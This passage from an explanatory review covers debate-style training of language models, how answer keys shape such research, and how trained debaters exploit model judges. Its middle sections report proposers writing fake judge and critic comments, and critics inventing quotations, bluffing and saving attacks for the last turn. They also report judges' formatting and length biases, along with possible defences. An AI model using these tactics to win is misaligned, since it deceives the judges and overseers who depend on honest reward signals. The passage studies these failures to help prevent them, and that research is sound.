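The way rewards are calculated suggests an explanation. The program runs eight debates on each problem and compares each proposer's reward with the average of the eight, so only differences within the group matter. Suppose a correct solution wins 90% of the time and a wrong one 50%, and an aggressive critic might reduce those rates to 30% and 10%. The proposer would then lose most of its debates, but correct solutions would still earn more on average than wrong ones, so training would favour them. The proposer would stop learning to prefer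 correct solutions only if the judge rejected everything, or rejected correct and wrong solutions equally often.

Wells and colleagues caution that their result comes from a single seed, although they say it was consistent with their other experiments. They also admit that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Poor prompting of the consultancy baseline could account for some of debate's lead.

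Kenton and colleagues also criticize the task. Qwen3-30B had already mastered most of MATH before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. Some of its progress may have come from learning to work within that limit rather than from learning new mathematics. The DeepMind problems left both the proposer and the critic more to learn.

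The experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate protects the judge, but they also set different length limits for the critic, which probably matters. A critic with 768 tokens can write several times as much as Bob could, and DeepMind's judge also failed when Bob had no word limit. In those preliminary runs Alice's accuracy collapsed too, whereas the Qwen proposer's kept rising. The Qwen runs may have been too short for a collapse. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 steps cost about $250, half of what Arcadia Alignment spent on selecting solutions and critiques for one question. Even without a critic, their proposer never reached the point where accuracy starts to fall, so their experiment could not have shown whether debate prevents the fall.

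### Whether the critic has to train too

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the failure of the frozen critics that Bob, the critic, must be trained together with Alice, the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments suggest otherwise, since adding an ordinary critic usually improved the proposer's accuracy and strengthening the critic made almost no further difference.

Both results could be correct, because selection gives a proposer no chance to learn which mistakes a critic misses. In training, Alice keeps changing. If Bob stays the same, he and the judge together act as a fixed judge, and Alice can gradually learn which mistakes they tend to miss. The DeepMind team hypothesises that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. If Bob trains as well, he can learn to look for those of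 Alice's mistakes that have begun to go undetected.

Another DeepMind result suggests that such habits spread easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than her ability to solve problems did when she was trained with answer-key reward. The researchers suggest that mathematical skills are often specific to a problem, while a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems. Alice may therefore learn to fool the judge on all problems from a few on which she can already do it. Selection cannot reproduce this effect, so a fixed critic probably looks safer under selection than it would be in training.

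Arcadia Alignment suggests something similar. Its selection was never strong enough to make the proposer's gains against a critic level off or reverse, and a stronger critic might help only once that happens. Its critics also had no private reasoning, while Bob could check an objection before raising it.

Still, the DeepMind evidence on frozen critics is weak. The experiments were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them and describes the critics only as models used through an API. The critics may have done badly because they were poor from the start rather than because they were frozen.

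*RLAC* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, though on a different task. Its method trains a critic to find the test that a piece of generated text or code is most likely to fail. With a fixed critic, the model's success rate at writing programs levelled off at 92.1%. With a critic trained alongside the model, it reached 93.3%, or about 15% fewer failures. The fixed critic came to propose minor variations of its earlier tests, and the model passed them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

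However, the *RLAC* critic also learns from an external checker, which confirms whether the program fails the test. Bob has only the judge to convince, so training could make him more misleading as well as better at finding mistakes. To isolate the effect of training the critic when a model is the only judge, researchers would need to start every critic from the same model as Alice, then train it in some runs and keep it fixed in others. Wells and colleagues say a fixed critic is the comparison they would most like to add.

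## Where the answer key enters when it is not the reward

Arnesen and colleagues report that their judge became more accurate "without the requirement of a ground truth supervision signal", and Kenton and colleagues write that they used correct answers only for evaluation. Both statements are true of the reward. But researchers often also used the answer key to choose questions, write prompts, adjust settings and decide whether a method had worked. Anyone training models by debate on questions without a key will have to make those decisions another way.

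### What the claim gets right

DeepMind's debate runs used the answer key only to graph Alice's accuracy and the judge's MCC. The rewards came from the judge's votes, and the penalties for bad formatting and overlong critiques did not depend on who was right. If someone had shuffled the key before a run, those graphs would have been wrong, but the same settings and random choices would have produced exactly the same model.

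A shuffled key would have done more damage in the earlier studies. Arnesen and colleagues used the key to pick the two answers for each debate, so shuffling it would have changed the debates. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the debaters' reward came from the judge, but the judge was being trained on the correct answers at the same time. With a shuffled key, the judge would have learned from wrong answers, and its faulty verdicts would have trained the debaters.

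### One of the two answers is always right

In the New York University (NYU) experiment, the researchers' prompts told both the debaters and the judge that the question "has a single correct answer", and told the judge that it must make a decision. The researchers could promise this because they had used the answer key to pair the correct option with a tempting wrong one. Every debate therefore had a right side, and better arguments from that side could lead to better verdicts.

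Software also marked each quotation as genuine or invalid, which gave the judge some facts it could rely on. Anthropic's earlier experiment used a similar check, so strict that even a harmless copying error counted as a failure. These checks do not use the answer key, but they prevent a debater from winning by passing off an invented quotation as real. In DeepMind's mathematics debates, no software checked what Alice and Bob wrote, so the judge had to assess every claim itself.

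### Two wrong answers

In an invented example, a judge who cannot read a story is asked why its pilot turns back. The correct answer is that she is short of fuel, but nobody knows this. One debater argues that she is afraid, and the other argues that her commander has recalled her.

The debater arguing for fear writes two openings. The judge is 80% confident in fear after reading the first, which quotes a line about her shaking hands, and 60% confident after reading the second, which quotes her complaint about night flights. Under the NYU training method, the target preference for the first opening is about 0.80, the same as it would be if fear were the correct answer. The model learns to write openings like the first, even though the judge will be wrong whichever side it picks.

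Good criticism can even make the verdict worse. Suppose the judge starts by giving fear a 30% chance, a recall 30%, and some other reason 40%. The first debater then quotes a line showing that the ship's radio has been dead for a week, which rules out a recall. The judge should now give fear a chance of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.40), or about 43%, but a judge who believes that one of the two answers must be right will give it 100%. The debater then earns the maximum reward for a wrong answer by making a true point with a genuine quotation. Reasoning by elimination is valid in the NYU experiment only because the researchers used the answer key to ensure that one of the two answers was right.

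Debates of this kind would be common if debaters chose their own answers to hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, two independent attempts will both be wrong in 49% of debates, and exactly one will be right in 42%. If it answers correctly only 10% of the time, the figures are 81% and 18%.

One remedy is to let the judge decline to choose a winner. The research plan behind Anthropic's experiment allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, but it is unclear whether this works in training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training with debates that allowed draws did no better than training with no critic, although those debates had a critic challenging a proposer's answer rather than two debaters defending rival answers.

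With a proposer and a critic, the judge can reject Alice's answer without having to accept another one in its place. But training still compares her attempts with one another. If she writes three wrong solutions that win one, two and four out of eight votes from the judge, training will make solutions like the third more likely. An answer key would give all three a reward of zero, so training would not favor any of them.

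Some experimenters used the answer key to exclude questions on which every attempt fails. For its broader set of 30 questions, Arcadia Alignment accepted only those that the debater model had solved at least once in 50 attempts, but not every time. Nobody can apply this rule without knowing the answers.

### Decisions around the training run

The answer key played a different part in each of the researchers' other decisions. In some cases they did not need it.

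| Decision | Part played by the answer key | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions to use | shows how often the model is right, and so whether it can improve | how often repeated attempts disagree |
| How to word the prompts | shows whether reward follows accuracy | prompts that worked on other tasks |
| Learning rate and reward formula | none in the NYU experiment, which used win rates | none needed |
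| How long critiques may be | confirms that a limit works | win rates and critique lengths |
| Which version of the model to keep | shows where accuracy peaks | a stopping point fixed in advance |
| Whether to trust the method | shows whether answers or verdicts improve | results on other tasks, or expert review |

**Questions.** Researchers need questions that the model can still improve on and a correct answer key. Elasky and colleagues dropped several datasets because the answers were too often wrong, and others, including ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, because their models already scored as high as the quality of the key allowed. Debate sometimes helped find the errors. Transcripts from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, exposed problems whose tests did not match the written task, and the researchers used these transcripts to build a corrected version. They could do this because a programming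 task comes with a written specification to check the tests against.

Without an answer key, a developer could look for questions that a model answers differently on repeated attempts. But all of those answers could be wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will seem to have mastered the question.

**Prompts.** Arnesen and colleagues adapted earlier prompts "to improve results", but do not say whether they meant more wins or more accurate verdicts. In the smaller mathematics experiment with Qwen models, the researchers adjusted the prompts partly by checking how well the proposer's reward tracked its accuracy, which required the answer key.

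In the larger Qwen pairing in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, simpler instructions to the judge cut debate's lead over consultancy by about half. Without an answer key, both sets of instructions would have looked reasonable, and nobody would have known how much the lead depended on the wording. DeepMind's result was less sensitive to one prompt choice. Training led to the same behaviour whether the team told Bob to confirm correct solutions or to attack as strongly as he could.

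Arnesen and colleagues chose two training settings without using the answer key. They picked the reward formula by having the resulting models debate each other, and they lowered the learning rate for the second round of training because the resulting model won more debates. Choosing settings by win rate is safe only if winning more often goes with more accurate verdicts. Their experiment found that link for debate but not for consultancy, where tuning for wins would have favoured a consultant that was more persuasive but not more accurate.

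**Word limits.** When DeepMind set no word limit on Bob's critiques, they grew much longer and he won almost every debate. The team could have noticed both changes without an answer key. If the judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so a developer can tell that the training has gone wrong. If Bob won 65% of debates, it would be harder to tell whether Alice was wrong 65% of the time or the judge was too easily swayed.

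Peak accuracy, measured against the answer key, was similar for limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The result is therefore less likely to have depended on a lucky choice of limit.

**Versions of the model.** Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find each run's peak accuracy. They also needed it to learn that accuracy in debate stays near its peak, which makes finding the peak less necessary.

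Besides the version of debate that worked, the DeepMind team tried pairwise comparisons, numbered steps, draws, frozen critics and critiques of unlimited length. It used the answer key to show that the alternatives to debate did not prevent reward hacking. Comparing rewards would have been misleading, because Alice's reward rose higher without a critic than with one. Pairwise comparison also trained her towards the judge's preferences more efficiently than scoring one solution at a time did, so a developer without an answer key might have adopted it.

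None of these decisions can explain how Alice got better at mathematics. Choosing the best of eight designs conveys at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), far too little to teach a model to solve contest problems. The decisions may explain why the judge's votes remained informative, because the team could see which designs kept them so. The paper splits the problems into one half for training and one for evaluation, and describes no third set for a final check. If the team also used the evaluation half to compare designs, the final results may be slightly too favourable.

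Some uses of a key require few enough answers to be practical even in fields where answers are expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking, before using debate on a new task, whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This check requires correct answers for only a sample of questions. If experts can mark a few hundred answers, a developer can run it and then train on thousands of unmarked questions.

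### Giving the critic the answers

Kenton and colleagues did use correct answers to reward the critic, Bob, in two side experiments. Bob's reward had levelled off early in the main runs, and they wanted to know whether Bob could do better. They kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob to respond to Alice's solutions.

In one experiment, Bob replaced the judge and earned a reward for correctly assessing whether Alice's solution was right. He learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other experiment, Bob wrote for the usual frozen judge and earned a reward when it reached the true verdict, so he had to defend Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong. His reward rose only slowly.

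The policy model could evidently learn to recognise wrong solutions on these problems, but it had difficulty using that ability to change the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable, because Bob's task was different in each experiment. They did not investigate the cause of this difficulty, but suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may stick too closely to its first assessment.

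Noise alone could slow learning. Suppose a clear critique leads the judge to the truth 70% of the time and a muddled one does so 65% of the time. Over eight votes, the clear critique wins an average of 0.4 more votes. But chance typically moves each count by about 1.3 votes, so the muddled critique will often score higher. Training would need many comparisons to favour clarity. Bob also can't learn if the judge reaches the same verdict whatever he writes, because all his critiques then earn the same reward.

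If this reading is right, the judge limits what training can teach the critic, even when the reward is based on the true answers. Ordinary debate hinders Bob further because he gets more reward for defeating Alice whether or not she is right. This may help explain why debate training did not reach the accuracy of training rewarded with the answer key, though Kenton and colleagues say they do not know why.

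Training needs a judge that responds more to good criticism than to bad, so making the judge easier to persuade would not solve the problem. In the three pairings where debate helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Those judges could be persuaded, but a judge that follows an honest critic that closely may follow a dishonest one just as closely.

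So far, researchers have relied on known answers to build better judges. The plan that Anthropic shared with NYU called for training the judge extensively on questions with known answers. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts instead, but they still needed the answer key to check its calibration, because they could not count how many of its verdicts were right without the key.

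### Training without labels and developing a method without labels

DeepMind's debate runs are good evidence that a model can learn to answer more accurately from a reward that never uses the correct answers. But the team developed and tested the method on the same kind of problem, with the answer key available throughout, so it did not show that it could have designed the runs without the key.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes a test that would come closer to training without an answer key: researchers freeze the judge before training debaters on a new task. To keep the new task's answers out of development too, they would have to settle the prompts, word limits, learning rate and stopping point in advance. Another group could hold the answers and score the final model once. If the researchers saw a poor score, changed the word limit and tried again, they would be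 using the answers to develop the method.

No debate experiment described so far has met this standard. Arcadia Alignment starts with checkable tasks because it expects a method that fails on them to fail on less clear-cut ones too. This is a sensible way to rule methods out, but one that passes may still depend on adjustments its developers could make only because they had the answers. A test with a hidden key would show whether the method works on a new subject without such adjustments. Researchers would still need the key to score the results, so for philosophical questions they would have to find another measure of success.

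## How trained debaters exploit model judges

When a language model judges other models' work, some of its mistakes are consistent biases. It may prefer longer answers, for instance, or a more confident tone. Such a bias distorts the scores if researchers only use the judge to compare finished answers. It does more harm in training, because training reinforces any habit that wins votes, and a habit that exploits a bias can win votes on every question.

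### Biases that judges start with

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured biases in five judge models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the answer with a particular feature, minus the share on which it picked the other answer. An unbiased judge scores 0, and one that always picks the answer with the feature scores 1.

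| Judge | Bias towards formatted text | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The formatting test compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (marks that produce headings, bold type and lists). Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik also had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

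None of the judges had a bias above 0.04 towards the answer it read first. But the two answers in that test were identical, which makes it easy to declare a tie, and order may matter more when the answers differ. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that read images as well as text, found that some of them still changed their verdicts when the order changed. Researchers can cancel this bias by randomising the order, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their two debaters. This doesn't work when a critic responds to a proposer, because the critique has to come after the solution.

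Judges also tend to agree with whoever is speaking. Before Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that judges often prefer an answer because it sounds assertive, even when it is false.

Many judges also tend to give their own writing higher scores, as *MM-JudgeBias* found. This is hard to interpret because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, the model's own text may really be better. In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so a preference for that model's style should not favour either side much. But if there is no critic, the judge may be too lenient with a style it favours. DeepMind's judge and debaters were all Gemini models, but the team did not measure whether this mattered.

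### A proposer with nobody to contradict it

In DeepMind's runs without a critic, the proposer, Alice, learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, the absent critic. Kenton and colleagues found such comments in about 90% of Alice's solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Alice also used authoritative language, took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

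In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in numerical order, on top of a pile at various times of day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. Alice answered 128. She counted the 2⁷ subsets of the first seven letters that could still be in the pile and assumed the secretary would type letter 9 next.

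But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may not deliver it until later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the typing order, or it may already be typed. Adding up these k + 2 possibilities over every set of remaining letters gives 704. In her solution, Alice went on to imagine Bob finding no flaws and the judge finding the logic clean. The real judge repeated her argument and accepted it.

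During training, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge did not change, so something in Alice's solutions must have led it to check less. The judge may readily continue a verdict written in its own style, although Kenton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Alice gained from this commentary because nobody could challenge it. Inventing a Bob who finds no flaws would be of little use if the real Bob were about to speak, and the team did not see the same behaviour in debates. The prompts may also have encouraged the imitation, since Alice was told to expect scrutiny from an opponent named Bob, and the judge was told that Bob was absent but would win if Alice was wrong. The judge was also told to ignore persuasive language, but this evidently did not protect it.

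### What the critics learned

Adding a critic mostly removed these habits from Alice's solutions, though she still took shortcuts. Bob developed bad habits of his own. In most runs he was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. Some of his objections pointed to steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

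Bob also used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to rule against Alice because of some catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues call the content of his critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work. The standard judge usually resisted. In one debate, Bob accused Alice of contradicting herself about when a formula applied. The judge worked through the algebra, found that both her answers were correct, and rejected the objection.

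With the weakened judge, Bob mainly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. When Alice had a rebuttal, she also used capital letters and made accusations.

The critic in the smaller mathematics experiment, which used Qwen models, also learned to attack every solution. It repeatedly said in emotional language that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the longer debates, it found an even more effective approach, which was to tell the judge in its first critique that the solution seemed correct and then attack it in its final turn. The researchers saw similar behaviour with both judges, but it developed more slowly with the stronger one.

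### Why these tactics pay

Bob, the critic, earns only the votes that Alice, the solver, loses, so he earns nothing by conceding a debate she would win outright. A quibble that changes one of the eight votes earns him 1/8, and he isn't penalised for being wrong. Training compares several of his critiques of the same solution, so it favours the quibble over conceding, even though he still loses the debate. If Alice solves 75% of the problems, an honest critic should concede on all of those, but on each one training gives Bob an incentive to object.

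The tactic of agreeing first depends on the critic speaking last. In the longer Qwen debates, the proposer replies between the critic's two turns. By agreeing in its first turn and objecting only in its second, the critic leaves the proposer no chance to answer the objection. The early agreement doesn't hurt the critic, because the judge decides only at the end. It may even make the objection more convincing, since the critic seems to have changed its mind after a closer look.

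A critic with unlimited space can also try many objections. If each false objection has a 10% chance of persuading the judge, independently of the others, a critic with room for ten will succeed 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% of the time. Each objection takes only a sentence to make but may take a page of algebra to refute. Long critiques are even more effective when the judge takes length as a sign of quality. When Bob had no word limit, it won almost every debate, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to this bias.

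### How the proposer can improve while the judge gets worse

In the Qwen experiment, the proposer could keep improving even as the judge got worse, because training compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem.

Suppose that before the critic becomes harsh, the judge accepts right solutions with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.3. Afterwards, it accepts them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05. If half of the attempts in a group are right, subtracting the group's average reward gives these figures:

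| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a right solution | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average reward for a wrong solution | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Group average | 0.60 | 0.175 |
| Right solution, relative to the group average | +0.30 | +0.125 |
| Wrong solution, relative to the group average | −0.30 | −0.125 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 62.5% |

Correct solutions stay above the group average in both cases, so training still favours them, but less than half as strongly when the critic is harsh.

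The same holds for any mix of right and wrong attempts. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a right solution, b the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and s the share of attempts that are right. The group average is sa + (1 − s)b. Subtracting this average from each solution's chance of acceptance leaves (1 − s)(a − b) for a right solution and −s(a − b) for a wrong one. The overall acceptance rate cancels out, so the judge affects these values only through the gap a − b, which is Youden's J, one of the scores Elasky and colleagues used to check their results.

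A judge can therefore be wrong more often than right and still be useful for training. If the proposer now solves 75% of the problems, the judge with the harsh critic is right only 46% of the time, but it is still more likely to vote for a right answer than for a wrong one.

A smaller gap slows learning. Suppose each attempt receives a single yes-or-no verdict, and a group contains four right and four wrong solutions. With the harsh critic, the judge rejects all eight about 20% of the time, and the proposer learns nothing from those groups. Before the critic became harsh, this would almost never have happened. If the gap reaches zero, the reward no longer favours right answers, and training can only reinforce whatever else affects the votes, such as style. If the gap becomes negative, training will favour wrong answers. This could happen if careful solutions are easier for the critic to cast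 doubt on than short, confident guesses.

Without a critic, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions can also shrink because the judge accepts more wrong ones. If Alice learns to imitate the judge, and it then accepts 98% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, her average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.94. But the gap is only 0.08, less than a third of the gap with the harsh critic.

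This arithmetic is also why Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest Bob, whose critiques are not used after training. But their argument holds only while the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones, and rewarding a critic only for rejections does not train it to preserve that difference.

### Defences and what they cost

Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. The team's word limit, which reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess, leaves less room for false objections but doesn't stop debaters from making them. At the loosest limit, 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

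A drawback of the 150-word limit is that some real mistakes take longer to explain. Bob exposed Alice's error about the cubic equation in fewer than 100 words because a single false assumption had made her answer wrong. A flaw that comes from how several steps interact might not fit, so a tight limit could teach Bob to look only for flaws he can state briefly.

Adding a rebuttal round lets the proposer expose a bluff. In one debate with the weakened judge, Bob asked the judge to examine part of Alice's calculus without naming an error. Alice explained why the step was standard, and the judge ruled correctly. Across the runs, rebuttals made the weakened judge pay more attention to the mathematics, even though both debaters still used crude persuasion.

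An extra round helps only if the proposer can answer the critic's last attack. The judge did better in DeepMind's longer debate, which ended with Alice, than in the shorter one. In the longer Qwen debate, which ended with the critic, the judge's accuracy fell sharply. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the last word caused this difference, but the critic's tactic of agreeing first would make no sense if the proposer spoke last.

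**Simultaneous closing statements.** The Qwen researchers suggest having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. Arnesen and colleagues had both sides write simultaneously in both turns of their debates. This makes the contest fairer, but either side can still save a false claim for its closing statement, where the other cannot answer it. A rule against new claims in closing statements would help if the judge could reliably enforce it.

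**Penalties for spurious critiques.** Another suggestion is to penalise the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. This would address the basic problem that the critic loses nothing by raising a false objection. But without an answer key, the judge has to decide which objections are spurious, and the critic has learned to fool the judge.

Suppose the critic gains 1 point when a false objection persuades the judge and loses 1 point when the proposer exposes it. If the objection persuades the judge 25% of the time and the proposer exposes it 50% of the time, the critic averages 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 and would do better to concede. If, after training, such objections persuade the judge 60% of the time and the proposer can expose them only 10% of the time, the critic averages 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the penalty no longer deters it. A larger penalty might, but the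 judge will sometimes mistake a true objection for a false one, so the critic may also stop raising real flaws that are hard to prove. The proposer would also have a reason to call every objection false.

**Software checks.** Software can easily catch some of these tactics without another model. The NYU experiment used it to check debaters' quotations against the story. A similar program could search Alice's solution for the words Bob attributes to her, which would catch his invented quotations even if the judge missed them. Software could also remove bold type before the judge reads a debate. Changing capital letters to lowercase would be riskier in mathematics, where A and a may stand for different things. Neither program would catch a false claim in plain language.

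Developers can also try to make the judge less biased. Soumik had judges score each answer against a list of criteria, reason step by step and then repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but required about twice as many calls to the judge. The best combination agreed with people only 71% of the time, and the study didn't train a model to fool the judges. The DeepMind judge also had instructions to reason step by step, and Alice still learned to exploit it.

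Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts, which corrected its tendency to side with consultants. But a consultant trained against this judge still became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. Tuning corrects the weaknesses that researchers already know about, and training then rewards the debater for finding any that remain. Developers could retrain the judge whenever new tactics appear, but they would need a reliable source of correct verdicts each time.

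The Qwen researchers worry that fixing one tactic at a time could go on endlessly, with subtler failures replacing the obvious ones. Researchers have trained models with word limits, extra rounds, simultaneous speeches, quotation checks and a tuned judge, but they have rarely tested what each contributes on its own. The DeepMind team credits its word limits with preventing a collapse. Penalties for spurious critiques are still only a proposal.

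### Asking a second judge

A developer also needs to check whether a debater has learned to argue well or only to win with one particular judge. One way is to compare its win rates under the training judge with those under a judge not used in training, as Arnesen and colleagues did with an untuned GPT-4o. The correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

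The debaters' improvement therefore did not depend on quirks of the judge they had trained with. The lower figure for consultants suggests that they had learned tricks specific to that judge, but it may have another cause. GPT-4o had no tuning to stop it from agreeing with a lone speaker. If it already accepted most of what the untrained consultant said, training could not raise its acceptance rate much, and chance variation would weaken the correlation. This could not happen in debates, where only one side can win.

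Win rates with the training judge and the second judge can be highly correlated even if they rise much less with the second. Suppose four successive versions of a debater win 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of their debates with the training judge, but 48%, 49%, 50% and 51% with the second. The correlation is exactly 1, although the win rate rises by 30 percentage points with the training judge and only 3 with the second. Researchers should therefore also compare how much the win rates rise.

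Two judges may share a weakness. Suppose a debater trained with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge learns to win by using headings and bold type. By Soumik's figures, Claude Sonnet 4 would be a poor second judge because it favors formatting almost as much, even though a different company made it. Using GPT-4o would be more likely to expose the trick, but the developer could choose it for that reason only if they already knew which bias to look for.

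For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, which is kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. A stronger judge might well have noticed that Alice forgot the different times at which letter 9 could arrive. But a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger judge. If two judges disagree, the developer can't tell from their verdicts alone which of them is wrong.

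Questions with known answers give a more direct check. A developer could mix a few into the training set, keep their answers out of the reward, and measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong solutions to them. This would detect a shrinking gap between the two acceptance rates even if every available judge had the same bias. It would miss a tactic that debaters use only on questions without a known answer, such as an appeal to an intuition that the judge shares.

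## Whether skills learned in debate carry over to other tasks

A developer could train debaters on mathematics, where an answer key shows whether the training works, and then use the trained model on subjects that have no key. How well this works would depend on the model's skill at reasoning, its skill at arguing, the judge's resistance to exploitation, and how closely winning a debate tracks being right. Any of these can carry over to a new subject without the others.

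Suppose researchers train a model by debate on mathematics, then test it on history questions with the same judge. These invented results compare it with the model before training:

| Measured on history questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model answers correctly alone | 60% | 65% |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 40% | 60% |
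| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 30 points | 20 points |

The model reasons better about history. It also argues better, so the judge accepts more of its answers, both right and wrong. Acceptance has risen more for wrong answers, so winning is now weaker evidence that an answer is right, though right answers still win more often. If the judge had known too little history to tell good arguments from bad ones, winning would have had no link to being right even before the training.

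Most research on transfer reports only the first row of this table, so it provides evidence only about reasoning.

### Four training methods

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a model play simple games against itself. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for giving the answer that a group of models had reached by discussion. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, which trains a model to answer after reading two of its own conflicting attempts. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpyRL, a game in which players try to identify which player wrote from an incomplete text.

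| Method | What earns reward | Training task | Test tasks | Persuadable judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | winning under the game's rules | three simple games | mathematics, science, general knowledge | no |
| Debate, Train, Evolve | matching the group's answer | school mathematics | mathematics, science, common sense | no, but group members can sway each other |
| Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning | matching the answer key | competition mathematics | competition mathematics | no |
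| SpyRL | attracting few votes, or voting correctly | summaries, stories or mathematics | the same tasks and others | yes, the other players |

Only SpyRL makes a model's reward depend on readers whom it could mislead.

### From games to mathematics

SPIRAL trains one model by having it play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, in which two players each hold one card from a three-card deck. The rules of each game determine the result, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

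Winning is easier in some roles than in others, so the training program keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from each new reward. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its test scores fell.

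Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
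| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The smallest model gained 10.5 points without practising any mathematics problems, and poker alone produced 9.4 of those points. But training directly on mathematics seems to work better. Self-play on games raised the base model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 73.4% to 78.2%. In experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the same base model scored 82.9% after training with ordinary answer-key reward. The two groups tested their models differently, so this comparison is rough.

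### From group discussion to other questions

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, three models answer a question, read each other's answers, point out flaws and may revise their own answers. They stop when they all agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, a majority vote decides the answer. Training then rewards a single model with 2 points for matching the group's answer, half a point for using the right format and up to half a point for being brief.

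This method needs no answer key, but it rewards a wrong consensus as much as a right one. When the group agrees on a wrong answer, a well-formatted response of 120 tokens earns about 2.68 if it repeats the mistake and 0.68 if it gives the right answer. With an earlier prompt, models also often dropped a correct answer for another model's confident mistake. Srivastava and colleagues halved the rate of this uncritical copying by telling each model to find specific flaws and add a new step of reasoning before changing its answer.

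They trained six models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested them on other datasets. The abstract claims an average gain of 5.8 points on the other benchmarks, but the paper's detailed results give smaller averages:

| Test | Average gain over six models |
|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (harder versions of GSM8K problems) | 5.1 points |
| Easier science questions | 1.7 points |
| Harder science questions | 2.5 points |
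| Common-sense questions | 1.7 points |

The largest gain came on problems much like the training problems. Outside mathematics, the gains averaged about 2 points, and the smallest model got worse on the easier science and common-sense questions.

### New skill or better formatting

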